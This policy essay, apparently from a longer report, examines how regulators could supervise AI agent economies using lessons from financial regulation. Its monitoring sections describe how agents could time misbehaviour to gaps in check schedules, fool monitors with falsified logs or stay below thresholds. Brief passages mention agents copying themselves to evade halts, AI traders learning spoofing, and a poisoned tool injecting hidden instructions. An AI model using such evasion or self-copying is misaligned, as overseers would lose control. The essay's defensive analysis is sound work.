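An operator that decides which agents may trade can exclude competitors or charge them high fees. Companies are already competing for this position. PYMNTS's *Card Networks Use B2B Payments to Write the Rules for Agentic Commerce* (2026) argues that the most valuable role in business payments is becoming that of deciding what software is allowed to do. Tomašev and colleagues warn that powerful people or a collective of agents could capture the market's central infrastructure and disable its safeguards or turn them into weapons.

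EU law requires clearing houses to have objective, public and non-discriminatory membership criteria, and allows them to restrict access only to control risk. An agent gateway could follow the same rule, give written reasons for each refusal and offer a quick appeal. But a gateway could cite security for many kinds of refusal, and outsiders would find it hard to judge whether it had rejected a rival's agent because the agent was unsafe. Independent testing would help, as would a ban on gateway operators selling agents.

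Another option is to share control of the standard. The x402 Foundation began operating in July 2026 with 40 members and a promise of vendor-neutral governance, according to the Linux Foundation (2026). Shared control makes it harder for Coinbase alone to change the protocol in its own favour, but it does not determine who can use the companies that process the payments. In April, Bloomberg Law's *Coinbase, Cloudflare, Stripe Push to Shape Future of AI Money* (2026) reported at least two rivals to x402 as a standard for payments between machines. Breeden has warned that AI firms and payment systems could create "walled gardens" if each develops its own protocol.

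An intermediary that is expensive, slow or unfair also gives agents a reason to avoid it. Financial regulators discourage this by requiring more margin for many derivatives that do not go through a clearing house. A comparable rule for agents could make owners who bypass a gateway liable for all the harm that follows.

Public ownership would remove the profit motive for excluding competitors. Central banks already run some of the most important payment systems, including Fedwire in the United States and Pix in Brazil. The Bank of England is leading a public-private partnership to design new retail payments infrastructure, which Breeden said should support payments by agents. The operator of a payment system can see who paid whom and how much, but the operator of a compulsory gateway for agents could also see their messages and the tools they use. A government that owned the gateway could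 monitor its citizens or cut off its critics, so public ownership would need legal limits on what the operator may read and whom it may block.

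## Supervising agents at machine speed

A gateway that can block an agent's traffic prevents harm only if the order to block it arrives in time. A supervisor has to notice the problem, decide what to do and put the decision into effect, and all of this has to happen before the harm does:

detection time + decision time + action time < time until the harm is done

A bank examiner can often spend weeks on these steps. With agents that act several times a second, even an automatic system may be too slow.

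### A halt within 35 seconds

In *Managing frontier AI risk*, a statement from November 2026, OpenAI wrote that a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order.

To use invented rates, an agent that makes 5 calls a second will make up to 175 more calls in those 35 seconds. That hardly matters if each call reads a web page, but it matters a great deal if each one sends a payment. Suppose a failure is also spreading between agents, and the number affected doubles every 2 seconds. In 35 seconds that number would grow about 185,000-fold, though a real cascade would probably run out of agents first. If it doubled only every ten minutes, it would grow by 4 percent during the same delay.

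The 35 seconds begin only when someone gives the order. In August 2026, OpenAI aimed to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting suspicious activity, according to TechSpot. Staff then had to pause the activity if they could not dismiss the alert as a false alarm within another 30 minutes, a rule also reported in eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*. Under those targets, the agent in the example could make 18,000 calls before the halt order and 175 after it. OpenAI may have shortened the earlier steps since August. Still, a company with these delays would prevent far more calls by deciding sooner than by installing a faster switch.

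### Circuit breakers and the flash crash

Stock exchanges save time by deciding in advance when to halt trading, so nobody has to work out why prices are falling before a pause begins. Under the current American rules, trading in all shares stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7 percent below the previous day's close, and again if the fall reaches 13 percent, except near the end of the day. If the fall reaches 20 percent, the market closes until the next day.

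On 6 May 2010, American share prices plunged within minutes and recovered most of the loss almost as quickly. The two US market regulators, the SEC and the CFTC, published a joint report on this "flash crash" that September. Investors were already nervous when the crash began, and a fund manager's program was selling 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500, worth about $4.1 billion. The program set its selling speed by trading volume and ignored the price. High-frequency traders, whose software buys and sells within fractions of a second, passed the contracts back and forth. In one 14-second period they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings. Their trading raised the volume, so the program sold even faster.

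The futures exchange's software then paused trading in the contracts for five seconds. Buyers returned, and the price began to recover. No one could diagnose a problem in five seconds, so the pause must have worked by breaking the loop and giving buyers time to respond.

The pause did not protect individual shares. Many trading firms had switched off their own programs to check what was happening, which left few buyers. Some shares traded at a cent and others at $100,000. The market-wide circuit breaker did not trigger because the fall did not reach its threshold, then 10 percent. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at absurd prices.

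People still dispute the cause of the crash, and a London trader later pleaded guilty to manipulating the same futures market. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev and colleagues treat the crash as a warning that a similar collapse among AI agents could spill over into the wider economy. The crash also showed two problems to consider when designing a circuit breaker: a pause in one market can leave a connected market exposed, and a threshold meant for a very large fall can miss a very fast one. Cancelling trades limited the damage that the breakers had failed to prevent, but many things that agents do can't be undone in this way.

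### Slowing agents before stopping them

In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev and colleagues propose circuit breakers for the controlled agent market described in the previous section. Software would watch for warning signs such as a rapid rise in transactions between agents, one group of agents taking an unusual share of resources, or agents creating new tools at an unusual rate. The mildest responses would be local, such as charging particular agents more for each transaction or limiting how many calls they can make. The most severe would be to pause all non-essential activity. Any halt would trigger an analysis, and full operation would resume once the overseers had classified the problem and, if necessary, contained it.

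A speed limit is useful because it gives the supervisor more time. If a limit slows the cascade in the earlier example from doubling every 2 seconds to every 20, the cascade grows a little over threefold in 35 seconds instead of 185,000-fold. The limit has to take effect almost immediately, so software would have to impose it. But a mistaken speed limit does much less damage than a mistaken halt, so it is reasonable to let software act on weak evidence.

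The most drastic version in finance would be a kill switch that stops trading market-wide when faulty AI models cause a collapse. Breeden raised it in June 2026, but only as a question for research. She also said that relying on a person to approve every agent's action was "unlikely to be realistic".

A kill switch could stop all trading or only trading by AI agents. Stopping everyone is technically simple because exchanges can already do it, but it shuts out human buyers who might steady the price. Stopping only the agents would keep those buyers in the market, but every order would need a reliable label showing whether an agent placed it. Outside finance there is usually no exchange to close, so a supervisor who wanted to halt agents that book travel or manage hospital supplies would have to go through the platforms, payment services and model providers those agents use.

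### Overseers that are also software

Simple thresholds cannot decide every case. Tomašev and colleagues suggest three layers of oversight. AI overseers would watch the market in real time, enforce basic rules and flag anomalies. A second automated layer would place temporary holds on accounts or transactions while it gathered evidence. Human experts would review only the most complex, novel or high-stakes cases. All three layers would rely on tamper-proof records of the agents' actions.

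The temporary hold is the most useful part of this design. It lets software act within seconds and leaves the final decision to a person, who can take an hour over it without the harm growing. OpenAI's August rule has the same advantage, since an unresolved alert leads to a pause.

*The Agentic Regulator* (Kurshan, Balch and Byrd, 2025) proposes a similar structure for finance, in which the regulator runs some of the monitoring software.

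| Layer | Who runs it | What it can see | What it can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Module beside each model | The firm | One model's inputs, outputs and performance | Slow or isolate the model within milliseconds |
| Firm-level module | The firm | All the firm's models, with its trading limits | Trigger a circuit breaker or restrict access to a model |
| Regulator's agents | The supervisor | Anonymised data from many firms | Detect patterns across firms and issue new rules to the layers below |
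| Audit module | Independent auditors | Combined data and event logs | Check that the controls work |

In spoofing, a trader places orders they plan to cancel, in order to move the price. In earlier simulations, AI traders told only to make a profit discovered this trick by themselves. If several firms' agents each placed a small share of the fake orders, no firm would see enough to recognise the pattern, but a regulator's agent reading data from all of them might.

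The fastest layer in this scheme covers the least, however, and the layer that covers the whole market mostly alerts human investigators. This process is fast enough to catch manipulation that continues for days but too slow to stop a cascade that lasts a minute. To stop such a cascade, the regulator's agents would need the power to impose a speed limit or a temporary hold themselves. Kurshan and colleagues draw on experiments with individual detectors and have not tested the four layers together.

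Continuous monitoring is also expensive. TechSpot reported an estimate that OpenAI's monitoring would use about 20 percent as much computing power as running the monitored models. If a supervisor wanted every agent in an ecosystem watched that closely, it would cost a large fraction of what companies spend on running agents.

### Reading compliance from the ledger

Supervisors could monitor firms more quickly if they did not have to wait for firms to send them data. In *Embedded supervision* (2019), Raphael Auer, an economist at the Bank for International Settlements, proposed a way to avoid this wait in markets that record assets and trades on a blockchain, a shared ledger that many computers keep and that is hard to alter. If a bank's loans and debts were all on such a ledger, the supervisor's software could calculate the bank's capital ratio at any moment, without the bank having to compile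 a report or the supervisor having to verify one.

The ledger is good evidence only if nobody can profit from falsifying it. Suppose a bank could hide a breach worth $50,000 by bribing the people whose computers maintain the ledger. The supervisor should not trust the record if the bribes would cost $10,000, but probably can if they would cost $1 million. Auer also expected the system to need courts and other institutions behind it, because a ledger can show that a bank owns a token representing a house but not that the house exists.

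Several conditions would have to hold before a supervisor could read agents' compliance in this way:

- The ledger has to contain the relevant actions. Some agents' payments are already on blockchains, but a leaked file or a misleading message leaves no entry there.
- Each entry has to identify the agent and its legal owner, or an owner could avoid a limit by dividing its purchases among ten agents.
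- Software has to be able to check the rule. "Spend no more than $5,000 a day without approval" is easy to check, but "do not mislead customers" is not.
- The check has to come before the action takes effect. Otherwise the ledger gives the supervisor very fast reports of harm that has already happened.

If all four hold, the payment system can block a purchase that would exceed the cap. This is closer to prevention than to supervision, and it meets the timing condition because it stops the harm before it starts.

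A ledger of everyone's purchases would also expose a lot of private information. Tomašev and colleagues discuss zero-knowledge proofs, a form of cryptography that lets one party prove a statement without revealing the facts behind it. An agent could use one to prove that it was within its spending cap without showing what it had bought. The supervisor would know that the agent had obeyed this rule, but would have less information for detecting dangers that the rules don't cover.

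### Direct links between supervisors' and firms' AI

A ledger records what agents have done, but in a crisis the supervisor also needs to know what they are about to do. *How central banks can meet the financial stability challenges* (Danielsson and Uthemann, 2025) proposes connecting financial authorities' AI systems directly to those of the firms they supervise. The authority's AI could query each bank's AI about how it would respond to a sudden fall in prices, combine the answers, and repeat the query with the combined effect included. This would work like the Bank of England's system-wide exercise, but each round would take minutes instead of months. The banks would share their likely reactions without sharing the underlying data.

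Danielsson and Uthemann worry that AI could speed up financial crises. After a shock, a bank does best to keep its risky assets or buy more at low prices if it expects calm to return, and to sell before anyone else if it expects a crisis. When AI systems make this choice, they may absorb small shocks smoothly but all sell at once after a large one. A crisis that once took days or weeks could then take minutes or hours. In the meantime, markets would look calmer from day to day, which might persuade supervisors that AI had made them safer.

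Danielsson and Uthemann want central banks to consider lending automatically once market indicators reach set levels, with rules agreed in advance about what borrowers must pledge as security. Unlike a circuit breaker, which halts selling, this lending would give borrowers cash so that they don't need to sell. The promise alone could help, because a bank's AI has less reason to run if it predicts that the money will arrive at once than if it predicts a day's delay while officials decide. For this reason, Danielsson and Uthemann think that keeping a person in the decision could make crises more likely.

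Danielsson calls the links technically straightforward in *How authorities should tackle AI challenges*. It is less clear whether authorities could trust the answers. A bank's AI might predict that it would hold its assets and then sell them, either because the real situation differed from the one it was asked about or because the bank benefited from a reassuring answer. Supervisors could compare its past answers with what it later did, but serious crises are too rare to provide many comparisons. Automatic lending could also release public money by mistake in response to a false price or a manipulated indicator.

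In other sectors, the nearest equivalent to emergency lending would be releasing spare computing capacity automatically when a large provider fails. The links would be harder to copy, because a central bank has legal authority over the banks it questions and nobody has comparable authority over the owners of shopping or scheduling agents.

### What monitoring can and cannot stop

Chapter 4 of *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* works out mathematically when monitoring can succeed. Nagaraj and Lee give the example of a trading agent whose borrowing is drifting towards a limit that it will reach in 20 seconds. A monitor checks the agent every tenth of a second. Because each reading is noisy and the monitor has to avoid false alarms, it needs about 35 readings, or 3.5 seconds, to detect the drift reliably. Restraining the agent takes another 0.05 seconds, so the intervention is complete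 before the borrowing has moved a fifth of the way to the limit.

If the monitor checked only every 30 seconds, 35 readings would take more than 17 minutes. Better readings would not help enough, because even the second might come too late. By Nagaraj and Lee's formula, this monitor must check at least once every 0.57 seconds. They also recommend watching what an agent attempts, such as the orders it drafts, as well as the results, because a brake that keeps the agent's borrowing within its limit also hides the evidence that something is wrong with the agent.

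So monitoring can work for harm that builds up slowly enough to catch and that someone can reverse. The chapter's main result is that it cannot reduce the chance of a sudden, irreversible act, such as a payment that nobody can recall once the agent has sent it. Suppose such acts occur at random, on average once in 1,000 days. The chance of at least one in a year is:

1 − e^(−365/1000) ≈ 31%

In the model, this figure stays the same whether the supervisor has one monitor or a thousand, because the monitors detect the act only after it is over. But if taking permissions away from the agent halves the rate, the chance falls to about 17 percent.

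The result depends on two assumptions and follows almost immediately from them. The first is that the irreversible act takes no time. The second is that the rate of such acts depends only on what the agent is permitted to do, not on anything the supervisor does while the agent is running. The chapter's simulation confirms the arithmetic but cannot test the second assumption, because it generates the times of the acts independently of the monitors.

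If the act does take time, monitoring can help again. For example, if a payment becomes final ten minutes after the agent sends it, a supervisor who needs four minutes to detect and cancel a bad payment has enough time to do so. Nagaraj and Lee accept this, but they count the delay as prevention because someone has to build it into the payment system beforehand. It is sensible to have designers create the delay that monitors then use.

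The second assumption is more doubtful. An agent that an attacker has taken over may search for passwords or try several accounts before it sends any money. Halting it at that stage lowers the chance of an irreversible payment, but the model assumes that a halt cannot do this. A halt after the first payment cannot reverse it but can prevent later ones, a benefit the formula omits because it measures only the chance of at least one. The result is therefore most convincing for a single catastrophic act that comes without warning, such as deleting the only copy of a database. For such acts, removing the agent's permission or adding a delay is safer than relying on a monitor.

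### Monitors with the same blind spots

Adding monitors helps less if they tend to make the same mistakes. If the correlation between their errors is 0.5, they are no more effective than two independent monitors, however many are added. Nagaraj and Lee give the example of five monitors that read the same activity log, where an attacker who falsifies the log deceives all five.

Every monitor in a system can miss the same failure. Suppose a coding agent's monitors all count how many files it deletes, but none checks which ones. The agent could switch from deleting scratch copies to deleting a company's main code without changing the count. Adding more monitors that count deletions would not reveal the switch, but adding one that checks file names would.

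If an AI overseer is built on the same model as the agents it watches, a false headline that leads the agents to sell may also lead the overseer to judge that selling is reasonable. Kurshan and colleagues recommend a mixture of monitors from different suppliers, ranging from fixed rules to AI agents. The fixed rules may be the most valuable part of the mixture, because a rule such as a daily spending cap, though crude, applies regardless of the news.

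An attacker may also take over some of the monitors. If the system averages their readings, a single compromised monitor can shift the average by any amount. Using the median instead lets the system tolerate compromised monitors as long as they are fewer than half. However, the median uses readings from uncompromised monitors less efficiently, and Nagaraj and Lee calculate that detection takes about 57 percent longer.

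If five monitors each check once a minute at the same moment, they leave a gap of 60 seconds between checks. If they take evenly spaced turns, the longest gap is 12 seconds. An agent can time its misbehaviour to fit the gaps in a regular schedule, so Nagaraj and Lee suggest varying each check at random within its turn. This raises the longest possible gap to 24 seconds, but nobody can predict when it will come. Staggering and randomising the checks doesn't help if all five monitors read the same false log.

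### The cost of stopping

Detecting failures faster means accepting more false alarms. In Nagaraj and Lee's trading example, tolerating ten times as many would cut the detection time from 3.5 seconds to about 2.4. The number of false alarms can also become very large when a system watches many agents. If it checks a million agents every hour and one check in 10,000 raises a false alarm, it produces 2,400 false alarms a day. If there are also ten real failures a day and the system catches them all, more than 99 percent of its alarms are still false. That might be acceptable if each alarm slowed an agent for a minute, but not if it shut down a company's agents until a person had reviewed the case.

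A circuit breaker can also cause the rush it is meant to prevent. In January 2016, China introduced a rule that paused share trading for 15 minutes after a 5 percent fall and closed the market for the day after a 7 percent fall. On 7 January, prices fell 5 percent soon after the opening. When trading resumed, investors hurried to sell before the market closed, and the fall reached 7 percent within about two minutes. The regulator suspended the rule that evening. The two thresholds were unusually close together, so the episode does not show that all circuit breakers fail. But agents could react to an approaching threshold much faster than those investors did.

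Tomašev and colleagues recommend that the exact conditions for intervention change over time and remain hidden. They mainly worried that agents would learn to stay just below a fixed limit, for example by spacing out their transactions. Secrecy would also make it harder for agents to rush to get out before a halt, but owners could not tell whether a halt was justified. A supervisor could publish a range for each threshold, choose the exact figure at random every day and reveal it afterwards. Owners could then check that the supervisor had followed its own rule.

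The greatest danger of a full pause is that it stops something people need. Tomašev and colleagues would exempt essential activity, but someone would have to decide in advance what is essential. The same pharmacy agent may order both antibiotics and shampoo, so the exemption would have to apply to tasks rather than agents. Every company would have a reason to call its tasks essential. An attacker who learned what activity triggers the pause could also close the market by producing that activity, without breaking into anything.

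Even a justified halt has to end safely. An agent may have cancelled a customer's old hotel booking but not yet made the new one, or passed part of its work to other agents that are still running. Tomašev and colleagues therefore want the market to track delegated tasks, so that an overseer can stop them together, and to have a procedure for resuming them. The restart could also overload the system. An agent that normally makes 5 calls a second could have 3,000 waiting after a ten-minute pause. Stock exchanges deal with this by reopening with an auction, which collects the waiting orders and matches them at a single price. An agent market could let agents back in groups, starting with those doing essential tasks, and ask owners to confirm any order that the pause had made out of date.

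## Agents outside the supervisor's reach

A halt order works only on agents whose operators have to obey it. The regulatory perimeter separates the activities or firms that a supervisor may oversee from those it may not. Financial business has often moved outside it to avoid rules. Agents can do so more easily than banks can, because anyone with suitable computers can download a capable model and run it without a provider.

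### Money funds and the line around banking

Shadow banking means doing what banks do without being a chartered bank. Money market funds, for example, invest in short-term debt and let investors redeem each share for $1 on any day, so a share looks much like a bank deposit. The Congressional Research Service's *Shadow Banking* explains that investors who resemble depositors may also run like depositors. McCabe's *The Cross Section of Money Market Fund Risks and Financial Crises* (2010) says the funds had neither a capital cushion nor insurance to back the $1 price. Although the funds were outside bank regulation, the SEC regulated them and limited the debt they could buy.

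Rules for banks helped money funds grow. Gorton and Metrick (2010), in *Regulating the Shadow Banking System*, describe how legal and regulatory changes gave these funds an advantage in attracting retail deposits. For decades, American rules capped the interest banks could pay on savings. When market rates rose far above the cap in the 1970s, savers moved to money funds, which could pay the market rate.

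When Lehman went bankrupt on 15 September 2008, the Reserve Primary Fund held $785 million of its debt. The next day, the fund announced that its shares were worth only 97 cents. Within four weeks, the funds that lent to private companies had shrunk by $450 billion, or 21 percent. Among them, funds for institutions lost 30 percent of their assets and funds for individual savers lost 5 percent.

The US Treasury stopped the run by guaranteeing investors' holdings. According to the New Bagehot Project's *Account Guarantee Programs*, the guarantee covered only money already in the funds when the Treasury announced it, because a wider one could have drawn deposits out of banks.

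Other funds besides the Reserve fund also had large losses. Cipriani, Holscher and colleagues (2013), in *Twenty-Eight Money Market Funds That Could Have Broken the Buck*, found that at least 29 funds had lost enough to push their share price below $1. In 28 of them, the company behind the fund voluntarily covered the loss, so hardly anyone noticed. Some of these companies were banks or their affiliates, so losses at funds outside bank supervision could still reach banks.

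### Goodhart's boundary problem

The economist Charles Goodhart argued in *The Boundary Problem in Financial Regulation* (2008) that a rule with any real effect puts the firms that must follow it at a disadvantage to those just outside it, so business moves outside. In good times, customers enjoy the better returns from unregulated firms and worry little about protection. In a crisis, they rush back to the regulated firms, and the firms they leave have to sell assets in a hurry.

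Money funds followed part of this pattern. Funds that lent to private companies grew by 24 percent in the year before Lehman failed, and the Reserve fund more than tripled after it bought riskier debt that paid more. That growth came from investors looking for somewhere safe after other places to keep cash had done badly, not from new bank rules. The interest cap of the 1970s is therefore better evidence for Goodhart's argument, but 2008 shows how much money can collect outside bank supervision just before a crisis.

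Supervised agents would have to keep logs, respect spending caps and sometimes wait for approval. An unsupervised agent could be faster and cheaper for its owner, while other people bore much of the extra risk. But if someone discovered a serious flaw in a popular open-weight model, its users might all switch back to supervised providers at once and overload them.

### Which agents a supervisor would miss

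| Agents | Why ordinary supervision would miss them |
|---|---|
| Self-hosted agents on open-weight models | No model provider keeps logs or can carry out a halt order |
| Consumers' own agents | Private individuals have no compliance department and file no reports |
| Agents inside AI companies | Rules for products may not apply before release |
| Agents run from abroad | The operator is outside the supervisor's jurisdiction |
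| Agents of non-financial firms that move money | Financial rules mostly apply to banks and brokers, not to their customers' software |

These groups overlap. A consumer may run an open-weight model at home, or use one through a foreign company's website. Agents inside AI companies can also affect outsiders before any product exists. For example, the Claude model that sent the false tip to the Philadelphia police was not working for a customer.

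Self-hosted agents have become more important because open-weight models are now close to the best closed ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how long ago a publicly available closed model first matched the best open-weight model's score on a combined set of benchmarks. On 3 December 2026, the gap was 93 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, and 177 days for the leading American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo. Kimi's gap was 64 days when Moonshot released the weights on 4 November, and it grows by a day every day until a better open model appears. Using a different index, the research group Epoch AI found an average lag of four months since January 2026.

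The lag limits how long controls at closed providers can keep an ability under supervision. If a supervisor requires those providers to log every agent's actions, an owner who dislikes this can get roughly the same ability without the logging about three months later. Laws take much longer to apply; DORA, for example, applied to financial firms only two years after it entered into force. The lag also gives supervisors a warning, because they can test a new closed model to learn what self-hosted agents will probably be able to do a few months later. They get less warning about agents inside AI companies, because those agents may use stronger models than any on sale.

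Users who switch to an open-weight model lose little quality. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, reported that Moonshot charged half the price of Claude Opus 5.5 for Kimi, and that the testing firm Artificial Analysis scored Kimi at 55 and Claude at 58. But few people can run Kimi at home. It has 3 trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up a model, according to Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*. Even at half a byte each, they take up 1.5 terabytes, nearly 50 times the memory of a 32-gigabyte laptop. Most users would have to rent computers from a cloud company, which a supervisor may be able to reach.

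### Agents that move money for ordinary firms

Financial regulators have focused on how financial firms use AI, but a shop or a household can tell an agent to pay bills, move spare cash or find the best interest rate. The agent can reach a bank account through the same kind of software connection that a budgeting app uses. The bank sees that its customer has linked an outside service, but it may not know which program is ordering the transfers or why.

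American law on deposit brokers was not designed for AI agents. Deposit brokers place other people's money in banks. This money tends to leave quickly for a better rate, so the law restricts how weaker banks may accept it. Bank regulators have no power over the brokers themselves, and have not needed it so far because banks knew when they were dealing with one.

An AI agent that moves its owner's savings from bank to bank does much the same job as a deposit broker, but without the bank's knowledge. The legal definition of a deposit broker may not cover it, because the definition exempts agents whose "primary purpose" is something other than placing deposits, and a general-purpose assistant spends most of its time on other tasks.

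Most bank runs start at banks that are already in trouble, but agents looking for the best rate could drain a sound one. A rule requiring banks to hold more cash against deposits that agents control would be hard to target precisely, because regulators cannot easily distinguish between an agent that moves savings and an app that only displays a balance. The rule would penalise both. It would also burden small banks most, since they depend heavily on ordinary deposits and loans.

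Congress could instead let the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation regulate these agents directly. The agency could make them identify themselves to the bank, or limit how fast they withdraw money. No run of this kind has happened, and the experts Crosman reported on thought one was unlikely soon, so Congress has time to change the law.

### Where control runs out

In their August 2026 report for the Australian government, Reid and colleagues at the Gradient Institute sort systems of agents into three tiers by the minimum set of rules that binds all participants.

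| Tier | Who sets the rules | Why one agent's owner can trust another agent | Whom a supervisor could order to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single owner | One organisation | It deployed both agents | The owner |
| Shared rules | A platform, or the members by agreement | The platform or agreement vouches for it | The platform and its members |
| Open environment | Nobody for the whole population | Only if it can verify the other agent's claims | Some participants, but nobody who controls the rest |

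A company chooses its tier when it decides where to deploy an agent. A bank can keep its agents off the open internet, or allow them only a few harmless actions there. Consumers make the same choice without a risk department to advise them, and many let their agents act with few restrictions.

Staying in a supervised tier does not fully protect a company. Suppose agents at 40 companies all use a free translation tool from a public directory, and an attacker alters the tool to put hidden instructions in its answers. One agent summarises such an answer for a colleague's agent, which passes the summary to a supplier. As Reid and colleagues point out, a company that has carefully checked its own agents can still be harmed by a shared tool it does not control.

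Basic supervisory tasks, such as identifying and counting participants, are also harder in the open environment. A commercial platform can issue identities to its own agents, but self-hosted agents have no such issuer. On Moltbook, a social network for agents, security researchers linked more than 1.5 million agents to about 17,000 human owners, an average of nearly 90 each. A supervisor who counted accounts there would greatly overestimate the number of independent participants.

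Stopping a cascade would require cooperation between directories, marketplaces and identity services that no single organisation runs. An operator that halted its part could face claims for the interruption, and it is unclear whether the law would protect it. In the worst case, an agent might copy itself, obtain computing power and keep running after its owner thought it had stopped. Nobody could then carry out a halt order, so the owner would need to have limited the agent's spending and ability to copy itself beforehand.

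### When rules push too much activity away

Suppose each unit of agents' activity causes 10 units of harm, and new rules cut this to 4. Some activity leaves the perimeter to avoid the rules. There it causes 15 units of harm, because the agents keep no logs and nobody can halt them. If a share *s* of the activity leaves, the average harm is:

4 × (1 − s) + 15 × s = 4 + 11s

Without rules, the average harm is 10. The rules do net good until 6/11 of the activity, or about 55 percent, has moved outside the supervisor's reach. The average harm is 6.2 if 20 percent leaves and 11.7 if 70 percent leaves.

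| Assumption | Share that can leave before the rules do net harm |
|---|---|
| Original example | 55% |
| Activity outside causes 30 | 23% |
| Rules cut harm only to 8 | 29% |
| Activity outside causes 10, as it did before the rules | No limit |

Rules can therefore backfire only if leaving makes activity more harmful than before, for example because owners hide their agents or move them to less secure software. Stricter rules also drive more activity away. If the strict rules in the example drove away half the activity, the average harm would be 9.5. If milder rules cut harm only to 6 but drove away just 10 percent of the activity, the average would be 6.9.

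A supervisor could easily misjudge the harm outside its reach. Suppose that harm is 8 in nine years out of ten and 78 in the tenth, which averages 15. In those nine years, the activity outside would look safer than agents did before the rules. Money funds looked similarly safe before Lehman failed. McCabe notes that only one small fund had lost money for its investors since 1983.

Figures from inside the perimeter can also mislead the supervisor, because average harm there can fall without any agent becoming safer. Suppose 80 percent of activity causes 5 units of harm and 20 percent causes 30, which gives the original average of 10. If all the riskier activity leaves, the average inside falls to 5. To find out whether total harm had fallen, the supervisor would need reports from victims as well as from supervised companies.

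### Regulating activities or controlling access

A company can sometimes escape a rule for banks by doing the same business without being a bank. A rule for an activity avoids this problem because it applies to anyone who does it. For example, a law could require a spending cap, enforced outside the model, for any agent able to move more than $10,000 a day, whether a bank, a bakery or a household runs it.

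Such rules still need definitions, and owners can look for gaps in them. The law already defines deposit brokers by what they do, yet a general-purpose agent may qualify for an exception. Enforcement is also difficult when millions of households carry out the activity. A rule for an activity cannot easily require a vital registry to plan for its own failure, so a supervisor would still need rules for systemically important organisations.

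Another approach is to place duties on the services that agents have to use. A compulsory gateway would be one, but several others already exist.

| Service | What it could do | Agents it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Banks and payment companies | Cap or delay an agent's payments | Agents that exchange only data or pay in digital tokens |
| Cloud providers | Check who rents large amounts of computing power, and cut off dangerous users | Agents on small models, private machines or foreign clouds |
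| Identity services | Link an agent to a responsible owner | Agents that pose as people |

A supervisor can more easily reach agents run from abroad this way, because a local bank can block a payment even if the supervisor cannot inspect the agent's operator. Agents inside AI companies could bypass all three services, so developers would need duties that apply as soon as an internal agent can affect outside systems.

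If each of the three services missed 40 percent of dangerous agents, and the misses were independent, only 6.4 percent would get past all three. The real figure would probably be higher, because an owner who avoids banks is also more likely to avoid large cloud companies. Posing as a person is also getting easier. Reid and colleagues note that capable agents increasingly defeat the puzzles websites use to tell people from software.

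Controls work best at services that people can't easily do without. A company can easily switch models, but it needs a bank to pay wages and taxes, so less activity is likely to escape bank controls than rules for model providers. Bank controls are most useful for agents that move money. Cloud providers and identity services matter more for harms such as a leaked file or a false medical record.

A supervisor can also give owners a reason to keep their agents under supervision. Website owners once had to pay for the certificates that secure their sites' connections. Let's Encrypt began issuing them free and automatically, and its use became nearly universal without any law requiring it. Reid and colleagues see it as the closest model for agents' identities, but no organisation yet has both the standing and the funding to provide an equivalent.

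### What to leave unsupervised

If every agent needed an identity linked to a real person, people could no longer use one anonymously to ask about an illness or contact a journalist. A cloud provider that had to check how customers used their models might also read confidential work. The provider would intrude less if it verified who rented very large amounts of computing power and examined their activity only after a specific warning. This would miss some dangerous agents, but it would spare most customers routine inspection.

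Restrictions on open-weight models would also hurt research. The developers of Tulu 3 released versions from before and after a stage of training, which let Begin and colleagues measure how that stage made errors more alike. Open models can also reduce systemic risk, because copies on users' own machines keep working when a provider has an outage. Regulation that pushed every hospital onto the same few supervised providers would increase the hospitals' common exposure.

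A fixed compliance cost of $200,000 a year is 0.02 percent of revenue for a company that earns $1 billion, but 40 percent for a developer that earns $500,000. Exempting small companies would help them, but thousands of them might use the same faulty model. Basing the exemption on what an agent can do would be safer. A small company whose agent only drafts text would then have few duties, while one whose agent controls medicine orders would have more.

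Like designation, wider supervision can encourage risk-taking by implying that the government would rescue the supervised firms. In a note after the 2008 crisis, the IMF advised governments to weigh this danger, compliance costs and new ways to avoid the rules before widening supervision.

Some agents cause too little harm to justify the expense of supervising them. Suppose 10 million hobby agents cause an average of $2 of damage each per year, or $20 million in total. Supervising them at $10 each would cost $100 million, five times the damage it could prevent. The calculation would change if one bad update could make them all attack the same payment service. Even then, checking the update and protecting the payment service would probably cost less than supervising all 10 million agents.

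## Who would supervise the whole system

Somebody has to designate agent platforms, run the stress tests and order the halts. In finance, no single body does all of this. The bodies that watch the financial system as a whole range from a committee that can raise banks' capital requirements to a board that can only advise. Lawmakers could model a supervisor for agents on any of them.

### Four bodies that watch the financial system

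| Body | Mandate | Data | Power to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial Stability Oversight Council (US) | Identify and respond to threats to American financial stability | Its member regulators' data, and a research office that can subpoena financial firms | Designates firms, and recommends rules that regulators must adopt or explain why not |
| European Systemic Risk Board (EU) | Oversee the EU's financial system as a whole | Mostly totals from other authorities; it must justify requests for data on single firms | Issues warnings, and recommendations on which recipients must "act or explain" |
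| Financial Policy Committee (Bank of England) | Ensure that the British financial system absorbs shocks instead of amplifying them | The Bank's own supervisory data | Sets a capital buffer for banks and gives binding directions in a few areas, such as mortgage limits; elsewhere it recommends |
| Financial Stability Board (international) | Coordinate national authorities and standard setters | Whatever its members share | None in law; it publishes standards and reviews members' progress |

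The American council used its power to recommend on money market funds. It pushed a reluctant regulator, the SEC, into acting but could not choose what the SEC did. In August 2012, the head of the SEC could not get enough votes from the other commissioners to reform the funds. The council published draft recommendations that November, and the SEC adopted new rules in 2014. One of these rules, which was not among the council's main proposals, let a fund suspend withdrawals when its cash ran low. In March 2020 investors ran again, some of them to get out before a suspension, and the Federal Reserve had to support the funds.

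Warnings and recommendations can also take years to have an effect. In November 2016, the European board warned Austria about the risks from rising house prices and mortgage lending. Nobody has to reply to a warning, so in December 2021 the board went further and recommended legal limits on mortgages. Austria's limits took effect in August 2022, nearly six years after the warning.

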